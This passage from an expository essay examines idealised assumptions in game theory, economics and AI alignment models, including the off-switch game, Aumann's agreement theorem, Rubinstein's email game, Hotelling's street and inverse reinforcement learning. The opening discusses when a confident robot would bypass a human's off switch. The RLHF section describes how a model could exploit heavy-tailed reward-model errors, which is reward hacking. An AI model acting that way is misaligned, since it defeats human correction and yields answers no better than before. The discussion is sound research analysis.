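In the File Deletion Game, the condition applies separately to each thing the machine might observe. Under this condition, uncertainty matters because a machine that sees no chance of harm has $L=0$ and gains nothing by asking. But uncertainty is not enough, since the machine with legacy code was uncertain whether running the code would do harm and still did better by not asking. *The Veto Variable* (2026) similarly requires both calibrated uncertainty in the machine and sufficiently rational decisions by the human.

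The result that the robot never has an incentive to disable its switch, however confident it is, holds only when $v$ and $c$ are exactly zero. If either is positive, a robot that is confident enough will stop deferring. Assuming a perfectly rational human therefore doesn't change the conclusion for many particular decisions, such as the first example with an error rate of 10 per cent, but a guarantee that covers all decisions depends on that assumption.

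The robot also has to estimate every quantity in the condition. If its estimates are accurate, its decisions to bypass the human benefit her on average, by the model's measure. She needs the switch most when the estimates are badly wrong, but those same errors may leave the robot with little reason to let her use it. So although the incentive gives a well-designed machine a reason to consult people, it is a weak safeguard against a badly designed one.

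Other designs try to make a robot defer without relying on its uncertainty. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), which includes the off-switch game as a special case, a machine learns from rewards when to ask. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), by Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, gives a shutdown instruction absolute priority, so that no amount of success at a task can outweigh disobeying it. A robot with these preferences would obey even if it were certain that the human was making a mistake. Designers would still have to install the priority correctly, but they would not also have to give the robot correct beliefs about everything else the human values.

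## Shared priors and common knowledge among rational agents

When the machine in the File Deletion Game asked for permission, the person could work out which kind of code it had. Similarly, a rational person who hears a well-informed colleague's estimate learns something about what the colleague has seen. The economist Robert Aumann used this idea to prove that rational people who start from the same prior cannot knowingly go on disagreeing.

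A fact is *common knowledge* between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that if two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those probabilities are equal. This holds even if they have quite different evidence.

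### Four boxes

One of Aumann's examples has four equally likely states, like a prize hidden in one of four numbered boxes. Ann has found out whether the prize is in the first pair of boxes (1 and 2) or the second (3 and 4). Bob has looked inside box 4. Each knows what the other checked, but not the result. They each estimate the chance that the prize is in box 1 or box 4.

| Box with the prize | Boxes Ann considers possible | Ann's estimate | Boxes Bob considers possible | Bob's estimate |
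|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | 1/2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1, 2 | 1/2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 3, 4 | 1/2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 3, 4 | 1/2 | 4 | 1 |

A person's *information partition* groups together the boxes that the person cannot tell apart. Ann's has two groups, the left pair and the right pair.

Suppose the prize is in box 1. Ann's estimate is 1/2 and Bob's is 1/3. Bob knows Ann's estimate, because it is 1/2 in every row. Ann knows Bob's, because she knows box 4 is empty. So they know each other's estimates and still disagree. The theorem does not apply, because Bob's estimate is not common knowledge. Bob cannot rule out box 3. If the prize were there, Ann could not rule out box 4, so she would think Bob's estimate might be 1.

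The proof starts with the true state and adds every state that either person considers possible. It then adds every state that either would consider possible in any of those, and continues until there is nothing left to add. The resulting set, $C$, is made up of whole groups from Ann's partition, and also of whole groups from Bob's. If Ann's estimate is common knowledge, it must be the same in every one of her groups in $C$. The probability of the event given $C$ is an average of those identical estimates, so it equals Ann's estimate. By the same argument, it equals Bob's. Since they share a prior, this probability is the same for both of them, so their estimates are the same.

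In the boxes example, $C$ contains all four rows. Ann's estimate is the same in every row, but Bob's is 1/3 in the first three and 1 in the last.

### From common knowledge to conversation

People rarely start out with common knowledge of each other's opinions, but they can tell each other what they think. Ann says "1/2", from which Bob learns nothing. Bob says "1/3", which makes it common knowledge that box 4 is empty. Ann says "1/2" again. With box 4 ruled out, she would have said "0" if the prize were in box 3, so Bob concludes that it is in box 1 or 2 and raises his estimate to 1/2.

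Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, proved that such conversations always end in agreement if the two people share a prior and have finite partitions. Assuming common knowledge from the start is therefore harmless if the model's conclusion is only that they will eventually agree. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis also showed that, for any number $n$, two people can repeat the same conflicting estimates for $n-1$ rounds and then agree.

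Agents who share only their estimates may also agree on a worse answer than they would have reached by sharing their evidence. Suppose Ann sees one fair coin land and Bob sees another, and they estimate the chance that the coins match. Both will keep answering 1/2, although together they know whether the coins match. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that such cases are rare, because in most examples different evidence leads to different estimates, so an exact estimate reveals the evidence behind it.

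All this makes the theorem hard to test by listening to people argue, because people who still disagree may not have finished their conversation. In *Rational Dialogues*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) proved that almost any finite series of opinions could be the start of a conversation between two perfectly rational people with a common prior. In one of their examples, the two agree on a probability of 1/4 for four turns and then jump to 3/4. The only exception is that when one person states a probability of 0 or 1, the other must agree at once.

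### How many messages it takes

An eventual agreement would mean little if it took a million years. In 2005 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, put a limit on the length of the conversation. He had expected to find that honest, rational people can disagree because talking takes too long, and he proved the opposite. If two agents take turns announcing their estimates of a quantity between 0 and 1, then after at most

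$$\frac{1}{\delta\varepsilon^2}$$

messages, their estimates will be within $\varepsilon$ of each other with probability at least $1-\delta$. To get within 1/4 with probability 3/4 takes at most 64 messages, and to get within 0.1 with probability 0.9 takes at most 1,000. The limit does not depend on how much the agents know.

The proof relies on a fact about rational listeners. Let $a$ be the estimate that Ann announces and $b$ Bob's estimate after he hears it. Bob now has all the information contained in $a$ as well as his own, so from Ann's point of view $b$ may turn out higher or lower than $a$, but its average is $a$. It follows that

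$$\mathbb{E}[b^2]-\mathbb{E}[a^2]=\mathbb{E}[(b-a)^2],$$

where the averages are over everything that might be true according to the shared prior. As long as the two estimates differ by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $\delta$, the right-hand side is more than $\delta\varepsilon^2$. Each message therefore raises the average squared estimate by more than that amount. Since the square of a number between 0 and 1 is never more than 1, there can be at most $1/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$ such messages.

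Aaronson points out that rational agents who share a prior would converse very differently from people. Suppose two such agents, Alice and Bob, disagree about the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050. Bob thinks it is 5 per cent, and Alice is about to tell him that she thinks it is 90 per cent. She should expect his new estimate to be 90 per cent on average, though few people enter an argument expecting the other person to move that far.

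Aaronson showed that the agents can send two bits per message instead of exact numbers, though this makes the constant in the limit larger. But the probability $1-\delta$ is measured by the agents' own prior, so the guarantee could fail in a situation that both considered very unlikely. The result also depends on what the agents are trying to agree about. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) shows that agents who announce which action they think is best may have to exchange arbitrarily many bits, even in games that a better protocol could solve with little communication. For approximate agreement about a number, though, unlimited time to talk is a harmless idealisation. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) extends this kind of result to estimates of several quantities at once.

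### Agents that cannot calculate everything

It is less clear whether assuming unlimited computing power is harmless. Aaronson considered agents that can only calculate the disputed quantity in any given state and draw random samples from the states that either agent considers possible. He showed that they can imitate a conversation between perfect Bayesians so well that even an observer with unlimited computing power could hardly tell the difference. The agents add a little random noise to their estimates to hide small sampling errors.

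The computation the agents need does not grow with how much they know, but it is enormous. Even for a very weak form of agreement, with $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both 1/2, the method needs more than $2^{36864}$ calls to these two subroutines. Aaronson expects that this number could be greatly reduced, partly because real agents can probably take account of earlier messages when they sample. His result removes one reason to think that limited agents must disagree, but it does not show that any real agent could follow the method.

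It also assumes that the agents can calculate the disputed quantity once they know the state of the world, but many disagreements are about that calculation. Lipman (1999), in *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience*, imagines a choice between $100 and a box that contains either nothing or $200, depending on the 10,000th digit of the square root of 2. A perfect Bayesian would know at once what is in the box, just as Schwarz's agent could factorise 82,717 instantly. Two ordinary people with the same mathematics books could reasonably disagree about the digit until one of them calculated it. The standard model cannot describe their disagreement because it has no state in which the digit is different.

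### When the priors differ

Now only Bob's prior changes. He gives box 1 a probability of 0.1 and each of the others 0.3, while Ann still gives each box 0.25. They know each other's priors, and the prize is again in box 1.

Ann's first estimate is 1/2, and Bob's is 0.1/0.7, or 1/7. When he announces it, Ann knows that box 4 is empty, because otherwise he would have announced 1. She repeats her estimate of 1/2, so Bob knows that the prize is not in box 3. Only boxes 1 and 2 are left, and his new estimate is 0.1/0.4, or 1/4. Each now knows everything the other knows, so further announcements will not change their estimates. Ann stays at 1/2 and Bob at 1/4, and it is common knowledge that they disagree.

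They would also be happy to bet. If Ann gives Bob 40 pence for a ticket that pays £1 if the prize is in box 1, she expects to gain 10 pence and he expects to gain 15. With a common prior, it could not be common knowledge that both expected to profit from the same bet.

The common prior is therefore a decisive assumption, but a small difference in priors need not have a large effect. Suppose Bob's prior probability for each state is within a factor of $r$ of Ann's. Once their estimates of an event's probability are common knowledge, the odds they give it can differ by at most a factor of $r^2$. If $r=1.1$ and Ann's estimate is 50 per cent, Bob's must be between about 45 and 55 per cent. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* also rejects the view that anything can happen once the assumption is relaxed.

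### Must rational people share a prior?

Aumann took the assumption of shared priors from the game theorist John Harsanyi, who held that people with exactly the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. Aumann admitted that his theorem might count against this view, since people who respect each other's opinions do disagree. But he did not think this evidence was conclusive, because such people might suspect each other of systematic biases.

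Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists accept that people have their own utilities but not their own probabilities. The standard theory of expected utility, developed by the statistician Leonard Savage, derives both separately for each person. Nobody thinks that one of two people must be irrational because only one of them likes spinach.

One reply is that beliefs, unlike tastes, are supposed to be about the world. Aaronson sets out an argument of this kind, which the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson took to its extreme. If two people have different priors because they had different teachers, they had the same prior before they met the teachers, and what the teachers told them is just more evidence. If their priors differ because of their genes, each has to ask how far to trust an opinion they would not hold with different genes.

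Aaronson nevertheless rejects the common prior assumption. He writes that five-year-olds at Sunday school are not updating a shared prior over all possible religions. Aumann had defended the common prior as a useful idealisation, whether or not it is true of people, but Aaronson thinks it does not help explain why people disagree. He also asks what would determine the shared prior. If it favours hypotheses with short programs, it depends on the choice of programming language, and AIXI has the same problem with its reference machine.

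Gul (1998), in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, questions whether the common prior assumption makes sense. The model describes people who started with a prior and then received information. Gul argues that if this earlier stage is only a mathematical way of representing their present beliefs, neither the stage nor the assumption that they agreed then has any meaning. If the stage is supposed to be real, the theory requires much more than the Bayesian view does. Bonanno and Nehring (1996), in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*, answer the charge that the assumption is meaningless by characterising versions of it without appealing to an earlier stage. Roughly, people's present beliefs could have come from a common prior if there is no bet that they commonly know to be favourable to each of them.

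This gives the assumption a meaning, but it does not show that rational people must satisfy it. Showing that would require identifying the rational prior, and there is no generally accepted way to do so. The assumption is more plausible in special cases. For example, two doctors who take the frequency of a disease from the same national survey start from the same prior when they interpret a patient's tests.

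### Errors that preserve agreement and errors that destroy it

Geanakoplos (2021), in *Game Theory Without Partitions, and Applications to Speculation and Consensus*, keeps the common prior but lets agents mishandle their evidence. In one example, a decaying ozone layer would emit gamma rays. If the rays appear, scientists work out the cause. If there are none, the scientists don't think to treat their absence as evidence and remain unsure, whereas a perfect Bayesian would infer that the ozone layer is not decaying.

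Geanakoplos proves that agents who make errors still cannot agree to disagree if they never rule out the truth and their errors are *balanced*. Roughly, errors are balanced if each set of possibilities that an agent might be left with can be given a weight so that, for any state, the weights of the sets containing it add up to 1. The averaging in Aumann's proof then still works. The ozone scientists meet both conditions, with a weight of 1 on "decaying or not" and 0 on "decaying".

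A game show gives an example of an error that fails the test. A prize is behind the left, middle or right door, with equal probability. The host, who knows where it is, opens a side door that is empty. If both side doors are empty, he opens the right one. Ann sees which door he opens and puts the chance of the middle door at 1/2 because two doors are left. Bob, who was out of the room, puts it at 1/3. Both estimates are common knowledge, since Ann's would be 1/2 whichever door the host opened. They can disagree forever, even though they share a prior and Ann never rules out the truth. Her error is to ignore how the host chooses a door, since he opens the left one only if the prize is behind the right one. The error is not balanced because the middle door is in both of the pairs she might be left with, while each side door is in only one.

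An error that doesn't prevent agreement can still lose an agent money. In another of Geanakoplos's examples, a bet wins 1 in a state with probability 3/7 and loses 1 in either of two other states, each with probability 2/7, so it loses 1/7 on average. The agent recognises the winning state when it occurs. In each losing state, he rules out the other losing state but fails to notice that he would have recognised the winning one. He therefore puts the chance of winning at 3/5 and accepts the bet, as he does in the winning state. His errors are nevertheless balanced, so he will never agree to disagree with anyone about a probability.

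### The electronic mail game

Aumann's conclusion still held when conversation replaced common knowledge. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) studies a different problem, in which two players have to coordinate when only one of them knows the situation. There, even a tiny departure from common knowledge changes the conclusion.

Ann and Bob each choose A or B. Conditions are ordinary with probability 0.51 and special with probability 0.49, the figures in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*. They do best if both choose A in ordinary conditions and B in special ones. Choosing B alone is always costly. The following payoffs, which are the same for both players, produce Rubinstein's result:

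| Conditions and own choice | Other player chooses A | Other player chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, A | 2 | 1 |
| Ordinary, B | −3 | 0 |
| Special, A | 0 | 1 |
| Special, B | −3 | 2 |

In ordinary conditions, A is better whatever the other player does. In special conditions, if the other player chooses B with probability $q$, B is worth $2q-3(1-q)$ and A is worth $q$, so B is better only if $q$ is above 3/4. If it were common knowledge that conditions were special, both players could safely choose B and get 2 each.

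Only Ann can see the conditions. If they are special, her computer automatically sends Bob a message. His computer confirms it, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message gets lost with a small probability $\varepsilon$, and the exchange stops when one is lost. Each player can see how many messages their own computer has sent. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the computers send 100 messages on average. After an exchange of that length, Ann knows that Bob knows that conditions are special, Bob knows that she knows this, and so on for dozens of levels.

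We can work out what they will do by starting with the case where Ann's computer has sent nothing. Conditions are then ordinary, so she chooses A.

If Bob has received nothing, either conditions are ordinary, with probability 0.51, or the first message got lost, with probability $0.49\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, he is 99 per cent sure that conditions are ordinary and that Ann will choose A, so he chooses A too.

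Now suppose Ann's computer has sent one message and received no confirmation. Either her message got lost, with probability $\varepsilon$, or it arrived and Bob's confirmation got lost, with probability $(1-\varepsilon)\varepsilon$. The chance that her own message got lost is therefore

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon+(1-\varepsilon)\varepsilon}=\frac{1}{2-\varepsilon},$$

which is just over one half however small $\varepsilon$ is. If it did get lost, Bob has received nothing and will choose A. The chance that he will choose B is therefore less than one half, far short of the 3/4 she needs. She chooses A, although she knows that conditions are special.

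If Bob's computer has sent one confirmation and received no reply, the chance that his confirmation got lost is again $1/(2-\varepsilon)$. If it did get lost, Ann is in the position just described and will choose A, so Bob chooses A as well. The same argument applies at each later step, so both players choose A no matter how many messages arrive.

In special conditions, they get 0 each instead of 2, as if Bob's computer had been switched off. A more reliable network does not help, since the result is the same whether $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 or one in a billion. They can coordinate on B only when $\varepsilon$ is exactly zero. As with Norton's ellipsoids, the ideal case has a property that the cases approaching it do not even approximate.

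### What counts as close to common knowledge

The game's players are close to common knowledge in the sense that a long series of statements of the form "Ann knows that Bob knows" is true. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) considers another way to be close, replacing the exchange with a mediator who informs both players in the same way. Suppose that in special conditions the mediator sends each player one message, and each message is lost with probability $\varepsilon = 0.01$, independently of the other. A player who receives a message is then 99 per cent sure that the other player has received one too. If players choose B whenever they receive a message, B is the best choice for a player who receives one, because the payoffs in the table require only that they be more than 3/4 sure that the other will choose B. The same holds for any $\varepsilon$ below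 1/4.

Neither player now knows that the other knows, so they have fewer levels of knowledge than after a single confirmed e-mail. But they have high confidence at every level, which matters more here. Switching off the confirmations in the original game would also help, because Ann would be 99 per cent sure that Bob had received her only message. In *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, Dekel and Gul report that different definitions of "almost common certainty" lead to different conclusions about which predictions still hold. With a strong definition, the players' equilibrium behaviour in the ideal case remains approximately optimal in nearby cases.

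*Faulty Communication* finds, however, that Rubinstein's result still holds when the messages are timed more realistically. It also holds for larger groups whose members meet publicly but never all together, so the result is not just a product of unrealistic details.

### Would real people coordinate?

Two real people whose computers had exchanged fifty messages would very probably both choose B. If so, the theorem is still valid, but at least one of its assumptions about the players is false for them. The false assumption is most likely that players follow the induction all the way from zero messages to fifty. Most people would see that the other player must know about the special conditions, and would reason no further.

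Someone who can follow all fifty steps may also do better to ignore them. If Ann thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that Bob will choose B just because many messages have arrived, B is her best choice, since 80 per cent is more than 3/4. Her own ability to reason is not enough for the induction, which needs both players to be rational, to be sure that the other is, to be sure that the other is sure, and so on, for as many steps as there are messages. Rubinstein's model removes common knowledge of the conditions but keeps common knowledge of rationality, and this second assumption is why each player misses a payoff of 2 in special conditions.

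## Assumptions chosen because the mathematics is available

Replacing every doubtful assumption at once would usually produce a model that nobody could solve. Most models therefore contain at least one *tractability assumption*, which modellers make because they could not otherwise solve the problem. Hindriks added this category to Musgrave's list. Newton made such an assumption when he ignored the planets' pull on one another. Fuller (2025), in *Tractability assumptions and derivational robustness, a match made in heaven?*, notes that the mathematics for including that pull came only after Newton's death.

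Needing an assumption to solve a problem is not evidence that the assumption is nearly true, or that the conclusion would hold without it. Sometimes an assumption chosen for convenience determines the conclusion, as in models of where sellers locate, what a high score is worth, and how people's goals are inferred from their choices.

### Two sellers on a street

In *Stability in Competition* (1929), the economist Harold Hotelling imagined two sellers of the same product on a straight street. Customers are spread evenly along it, and each buys one unit from whichever seller is cheaper, including the cost of the trip. The sellers choose where to stand and then set their prices. Hotelling concluded that they would both move towards the middle.

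A seller who moves closer to a rival wins customers who live between them and keeps those behind, who still have no better option. But moving closer can also make customers quicker to switch for a lower price, which pushes prices down. Which effect is stronger depends on how the cost of a trip rises with distance, and Hotelling assumed the cost was proportional to distance.

Fifty years later, d'Aspremont, Gabszewicz and Thisse (1979), in *On Hotelling's "Stability in Competition"*, worked out the prices for this case and for one where the travel cost rises with the square of the distance. In the table, the street is 1 kilometre long, travelling its full length costs £1 in both cases, and the goods cost nothing to make. One seller stays at the right-hand end. The results are for the other seller, with profit in pounds per customer on the street.

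| Cost of a trip | Position of the left-hand seller | Price | Share of customers | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to distance | At the left-hand end | £1.00 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Proportional to distance | 250 metres in | £1.08 | 54% | 0.59 |
| Proportional to distance squared | At the left-hand end | £1.00 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Proportional to distance squared | 250 metres in | £0.81 | 54% | 0.44 |

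The move wins the same share of customers in both cases, but the price rises in one and falls in the other. With proportional costs, a 1 penny price cut moves the boundary between the two sellers' customers 5 metres, however far apart the sellers are. With squared costs, the same cut moves the boundary 5 metres when the sellers are a kilometre apart and 50 metres when they are 100 metres apart. Nearby sellers therefore gain much more from undercutting each other, and the best positions are the two ends of the street.

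Hotelling's argument also fails under its own assumptions. Suppose that trips cost £1 per kilometre and the sellers stand 200 metres apart, each 400 metres from an end of the street. Under his formula, both charge £1 and earn 50 pence per customer on the street. But a seller who charged just under 80 pence would win every customer, including those behind the other seller, and earn almost 80 pence per customer. The other would then cut its price too. Once prices are very low, a seller earns more by raising its price and serving only nearby customers, which makes undercutting attractive again, so no pair of prices is stable.

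D'Aspremont and colleagues showed that when the sellers are placed symmetrically, stable prices exist only if each seller is within a quarter of the street's length from its own end, or if both stand at the same spot, where competition drives the price to zero. The formula that seems to show the sellers moving to the middle therefore stops applying before they get there. Hotelling noticed in a footnote that his prices failed for some positions, but the ones he proposed instead were not stable either. Pitchik and Osborne (1987), in *Equilibrium in Hotelling's Model of Spatial Competition*, note that the economist William Vickrey had found the problem independently in 1964.

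D'Aspremont and colleagues also chose the squared cost for convenience. They wanted an example close to Hotelling's in which stable prices always exist, and they warn that other costs that rise ever faster with distance do not guarantee this. So they refuted a general claim about sellers without establishing the opposite one. A later note by the same economists, *Product differences and prices*, shows that under assumptions like Hotelling's, no example can have both stable prices at every pair of positions and sellers who have an incentive to move together. Part of the reason is that sellers at the same spot earn nothing, so the last step towards each other cannot raise their profits.

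### What a high score is worth

Suppose an employer hires whichever applicant scores highest on a test. The score $U$ is the applicant's true value $V$ plus an error $X$:

$$U=V+X.$$

A statistician would usually assume that both parts follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) because the expected true value is then a fixed fraction of the score. If both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the fraction is one half, so a score of 10 implies an expected true value of 5.

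If the error instead follows a *Cauchy distribution*, its curve still has a single central peak, but extreme values are far more common. A standard Cauchy error exceeds 10 about 3 per cent of the time, while a standard normal error does so about once in $10^{23}$ cases.

| Score | Expected true value with normal error | Expected true value with Cauchy error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.57 |
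| 10 | 5 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.02 |

When an applicant's true value and the error in their score are both normally distributed, a score of 10 is far more likely to come from a true value of 5 and an error of 5 than from an ordinary applicant with an error of 10. With a Cauchy error, the ordinary applicant is the likelier explanation. In that case, once the score passes about 3, a higher score lowers the estimate of the applicant's true value.

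The same sum describes a common way of training language models, *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. Developers use people's ratings to build a reward model, which scores answers, and then train the language model to get high scores. The reward model makes errors, so developers usually subtract from the score a penalty for moving away from the original language model. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the same measure used to identify which wrong hypothesis a misspecified learner settles on.

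Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) asked in *Catastrophic Goodhart* whether this penalty is enough. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. The answer depends on whether the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Cauchy errors are heavy-tailed and normal errors are *light-tailed*.

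Two of their theorems generalise the table, assuming that the true value and the error are independent. If the error has a heavy enough tail compared with the true value, selecting for higher and higher scores brings the expected true value back to its ordinary average. If the error's tail is light enough and true values have no upper limit, the expected true value grows without limit.

Another theorem, about the penalty, applies to any heavy-tailed reward with a finite mean, which excludes the Cauchy distribution. Suppose the original model's answers receive a reward above $t$ with probability $1/t^3$, so that one answer in a billion has a reward above 1,000. A trained model that gives such answers once in a hundred, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average reward by at least about 10, at a divergence of only about 0.15. If it instead gives answers with rewards above a million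 once in 100,000, the gain is the same and the divergence drops to about 0.0003. With a light tail, where the probability of a reward above $t$ is $e^{-t}$, the divergence would be about 10 in both cases.

In the heavy-tailed case, a model can therefore earn a very high average reward while staying almost identical to the original. If the high rewards come from errors in the reward, the model's answers are no better than before. This shows that such models exist, but Kwa and colleagues note that training may not find them.

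They also tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, on random strings and on text from a language model. Most of the score distributions looked light-tailed, though the larger model's distribution for random strings was ambiguous. They then searched for strings with unusually high rewards. Giving the best one in 1 per cent of answers would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, at a divergence of more than 13. The search found no sign of the catastrophe, but it covered a tiny part of more than $10^{2000}$ possible strings and could have missed something.

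Yet earlier experiments had found that pushing a reward model's score too high makes answers worse, which should not happen if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think the false assumption is independence, which is also mathematically convenient. In their example, true values are normally distributed. Errors are zero except for answers with a true value between −1 and 1, where they are normally distributed and fairly large. Very high scores then come almost entirely from these mediocre answers, even though neither the true values nor the errors are heavy-tailed.

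Limiting rewards to a fixed range would remove heavy tails, but it can introduce a new error. If a trading program's rewards had a ceiling and a floor, the size of a gain or loss beyond those limits would not affect its reward.

### Inferring what people want from what they do

A machine that is meant to serve someone's goals could try to infer them from the person's behaviour, which is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. It needs a model of how goals lead to choices. If the model says that people always choose the best option, one slip is enough to rule out their true goals for good. Researchers therefore often use the *noisily rational* or *Boltzmann* model, in which a person picks option $a$ with probability

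$$P(a)=\frac{e^{\beta V(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta V(b)}}.$$

$V(a)$ is the option's value to the person, and $\beta$ is how reliably the person picks better options. At $\beta=0$ the choice is random, and when $\beta$ is very large the person almost always picks the best. The formula is smooth and never gives an option a probability of zero, so a computer can adjust the values little by little until they fit the observed choices. With two options, if someone picks $a$ over $b$ with probability $p$, the difference in value is

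$$V(a)-V(b)=\frac1\beta\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Someone who chooses tea over coffee 73 per cent of the time, with $\beta=1$, values tea about 1 unit more.

The formula implies that serious mistakes are rare, much as the human in one version of the off-switch game erred mostly when little was at stake. But some mistakes have nothing to do with the stakes. Suppose a person clicks "delete" instead of "save" one time in 200, however valuable the file is. Even if losing a particular file would leave her 1,000 units worse off, the formula gives a loss of only $\ln 199$, or about 5.3 units. A machine using this estimate would accept a 10 per cent risk of deleting the file to gain 1 unit, because it would calculate an expected loss of 0.53 units instead of the true 100.

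Other mistakes are systematic. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a person on a grid can go to a reward at the bottom or one at the top, but looks at most four steps ahead and sees only the bottom one. A learner that assumes Boltzmann choice concludes that the top reward cannot be much better, since the person would otherwise have gone there. Watching the person repeat the mistake strengthens this conclusion. In the paper's simulations, a learner that knew the person's kind of irrationality inferred rewards better for some kinds than for others, but these differences were much smaller than the harm from wrongly assuming Boltzmann choice.

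The Boltzmann model is still better than assuming perfect choice. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that a learner who assumes perfect choice can tolerate no error in that assumption, while one who assumes the Boltzmann model can tolerate many kinds. But in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they measured how far the inferred goals could be from the true ones and concluded that very mild errors in the model of behaviour can lead to very large errors in the inferred goals.

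Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful view, though they began with a similar negative result. They showed that when actions vary continuously, for any set of observed choices there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose goals the learner gets badly wrong, with a squared error more than half the largest possible. However, the proof constructs this person by altering behaviour at exactly the observed actions, which is unlikely to happen by accident.

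Their positive result limits the error for better-behaved cases. If $\theta$ stands for the numbers that describe the person's goals, and $\hat\theta$ for the learner's estimate, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\theta-\theta\|^2\le\frac{2}{c}\,D,$$

where $D$ is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the person's real behaviour and the model's prediction. Halving $D$ therefore halves the limit. The constant $c$ measures how sharply a choice distinguishes one set of goals from another. The theorem requires $c$ to be positive, and rules out people who, for example, prefer chocolate to vanilla but switch to vanilla when chocolate gets even better. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that breaks this condition. But in their experiments with grid worlds and a lunar landing game, including one with data from real people, small errors in the model did not produce large errors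 in the goals.

The limit is weaker when $c$ is smaller. For a Boltzmann choice between two options with $\beta=1$, $c$ can be no greater than $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of choosing the better option. So $2/c$ is at least 8 when the person is equally likely to choose either option, and at least 400 when they pick the better one 199 times in 200. The limit is therefore weakest for options that people almost always avoid, which include the most harmful ones.

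Hong and colleagues also assume that the observed choices would identify the person's goals if the model were correct. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider a learner that knows nothing about how the person turns goals into behaviour. They describe a person as a reward function and a *planner*, a rule for turning goals into actions. Someone who eats chocolate every afternoon might like it and choose well, hate it and always choose the worst option, or have no preferences and follow a fixed routine.

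All three descriptions fit everything the person will ever do. Any reward function fits any behaviour when paired with a suitable planner. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that favouring simple descriptions does not help here, though favouring simple labellings made learning possible in the mushroom example. Real human psychology takes a long program to describe, but "follows this routine and wants nothing" takes little more than a description of the routine. Reversing both the planner and the goals adds almost nothing to the description's length, so one cannot tell a person's goals from their exact opposite by preferring short programs. Like AIXI's prior, this measure of length depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann assume a reasonable one.

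The learner needs an assumption about goals or planning that it cannot get from observation alone, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a *normative assumption*. Assuming that $\beta$ is positive is one example, because it rules out the person who hates chocolate and always chooses badly. This is surely right for most people most of the time, but it means that a formula popular for its smoothness also includes an assumption about what people want.

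### The case against convenient models

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright thinks that results of this kind are typical of economic theory. *The limits of causal order, from economics to physics* (Cartwright 2002) examines a model by the economist Christopher Pissarides in which unemployment prolongs itself because people out of work lose skills, so employers expect less profit from hiring and create fewer jobs. Cartwright lists sixteen assumptions behind the result. For example, every worker spends exactly two periods in the job market, every job lasts one period, and everyone has the same chance of finding work, whatever they do.

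Cartwright explains such assumptions by comparing economics with physics. A concept such as force has exact mathematical relations to other concepts, but "job" and "skill" do not. Economists therefore get exact results by imagining circumstances "constrained in just the right way", though they do not want the lesson to depend on those circumstances. Pissarides partly met this objection by letting workers search in different ways in later versions of his model, but Cartwright notes that each version needs its own careful adjustments.

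In *The vanity of rigour in economics*, Cartwright (2007) defends false assumptions that work like Galileo's efforts to make his planes as frictionless as possible, but warns that others can be totally misleading. Hotelling's street contains both kinds. Assuming that the two sellers' goods are identical lets one study the effect of location alone. The assumption that travel costs are proportional to distance does not isolate an effect in this way, because the costs have to rise with distance somehow, and the conclusion depends on how the theorist makes them rise.

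The finance scholar Paul Pfleiderer is more concerned with how people use a model once it exists. In *Chameleons* (2020), he uses the term "chameleon" for a model whose assumptions have dubious connections to the real world but whose conclusions people apply to it uncritically. In his account, quoted in *Chameleon Models and Their Dangers* (Foss 2014), someone first builds a "bookshelf model", with terms that sound like the real world and assumptions that are not absurd enough for readers to dismiss at once. Later, someone takes it off the shelf and uses it to recommend a policy. Pfleiderer partly blames the habit of defending assumptions as standard in the literature, and the idea that all models deserve equal standing until somebody has tested them conclusively.

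The economist Paul Romer made a related complaint in 2015, when he coined the word "mathiness" for writing that mixes words and symbols without linking them tightly. A writer may prove a theorem about a parameter $\beta$ but call it "rationality" in the text, and readers may then accept a claim about people that the mathematics does not support.

### The case for them

The simplest defence of choosing assumptions for their tractability is that an unsolvable model yields no conclusion. Joan Robinson, an economist at Cambridge, argued in 1932 that one should ask whether a set of assumptions is tractable and whether it corresponds to the real world. According to Cherrier's *The Price of Virtue*, she thought manageable assumptions were likely to be unrealistic, but chose them anyway in the hope that better techniques would follow.

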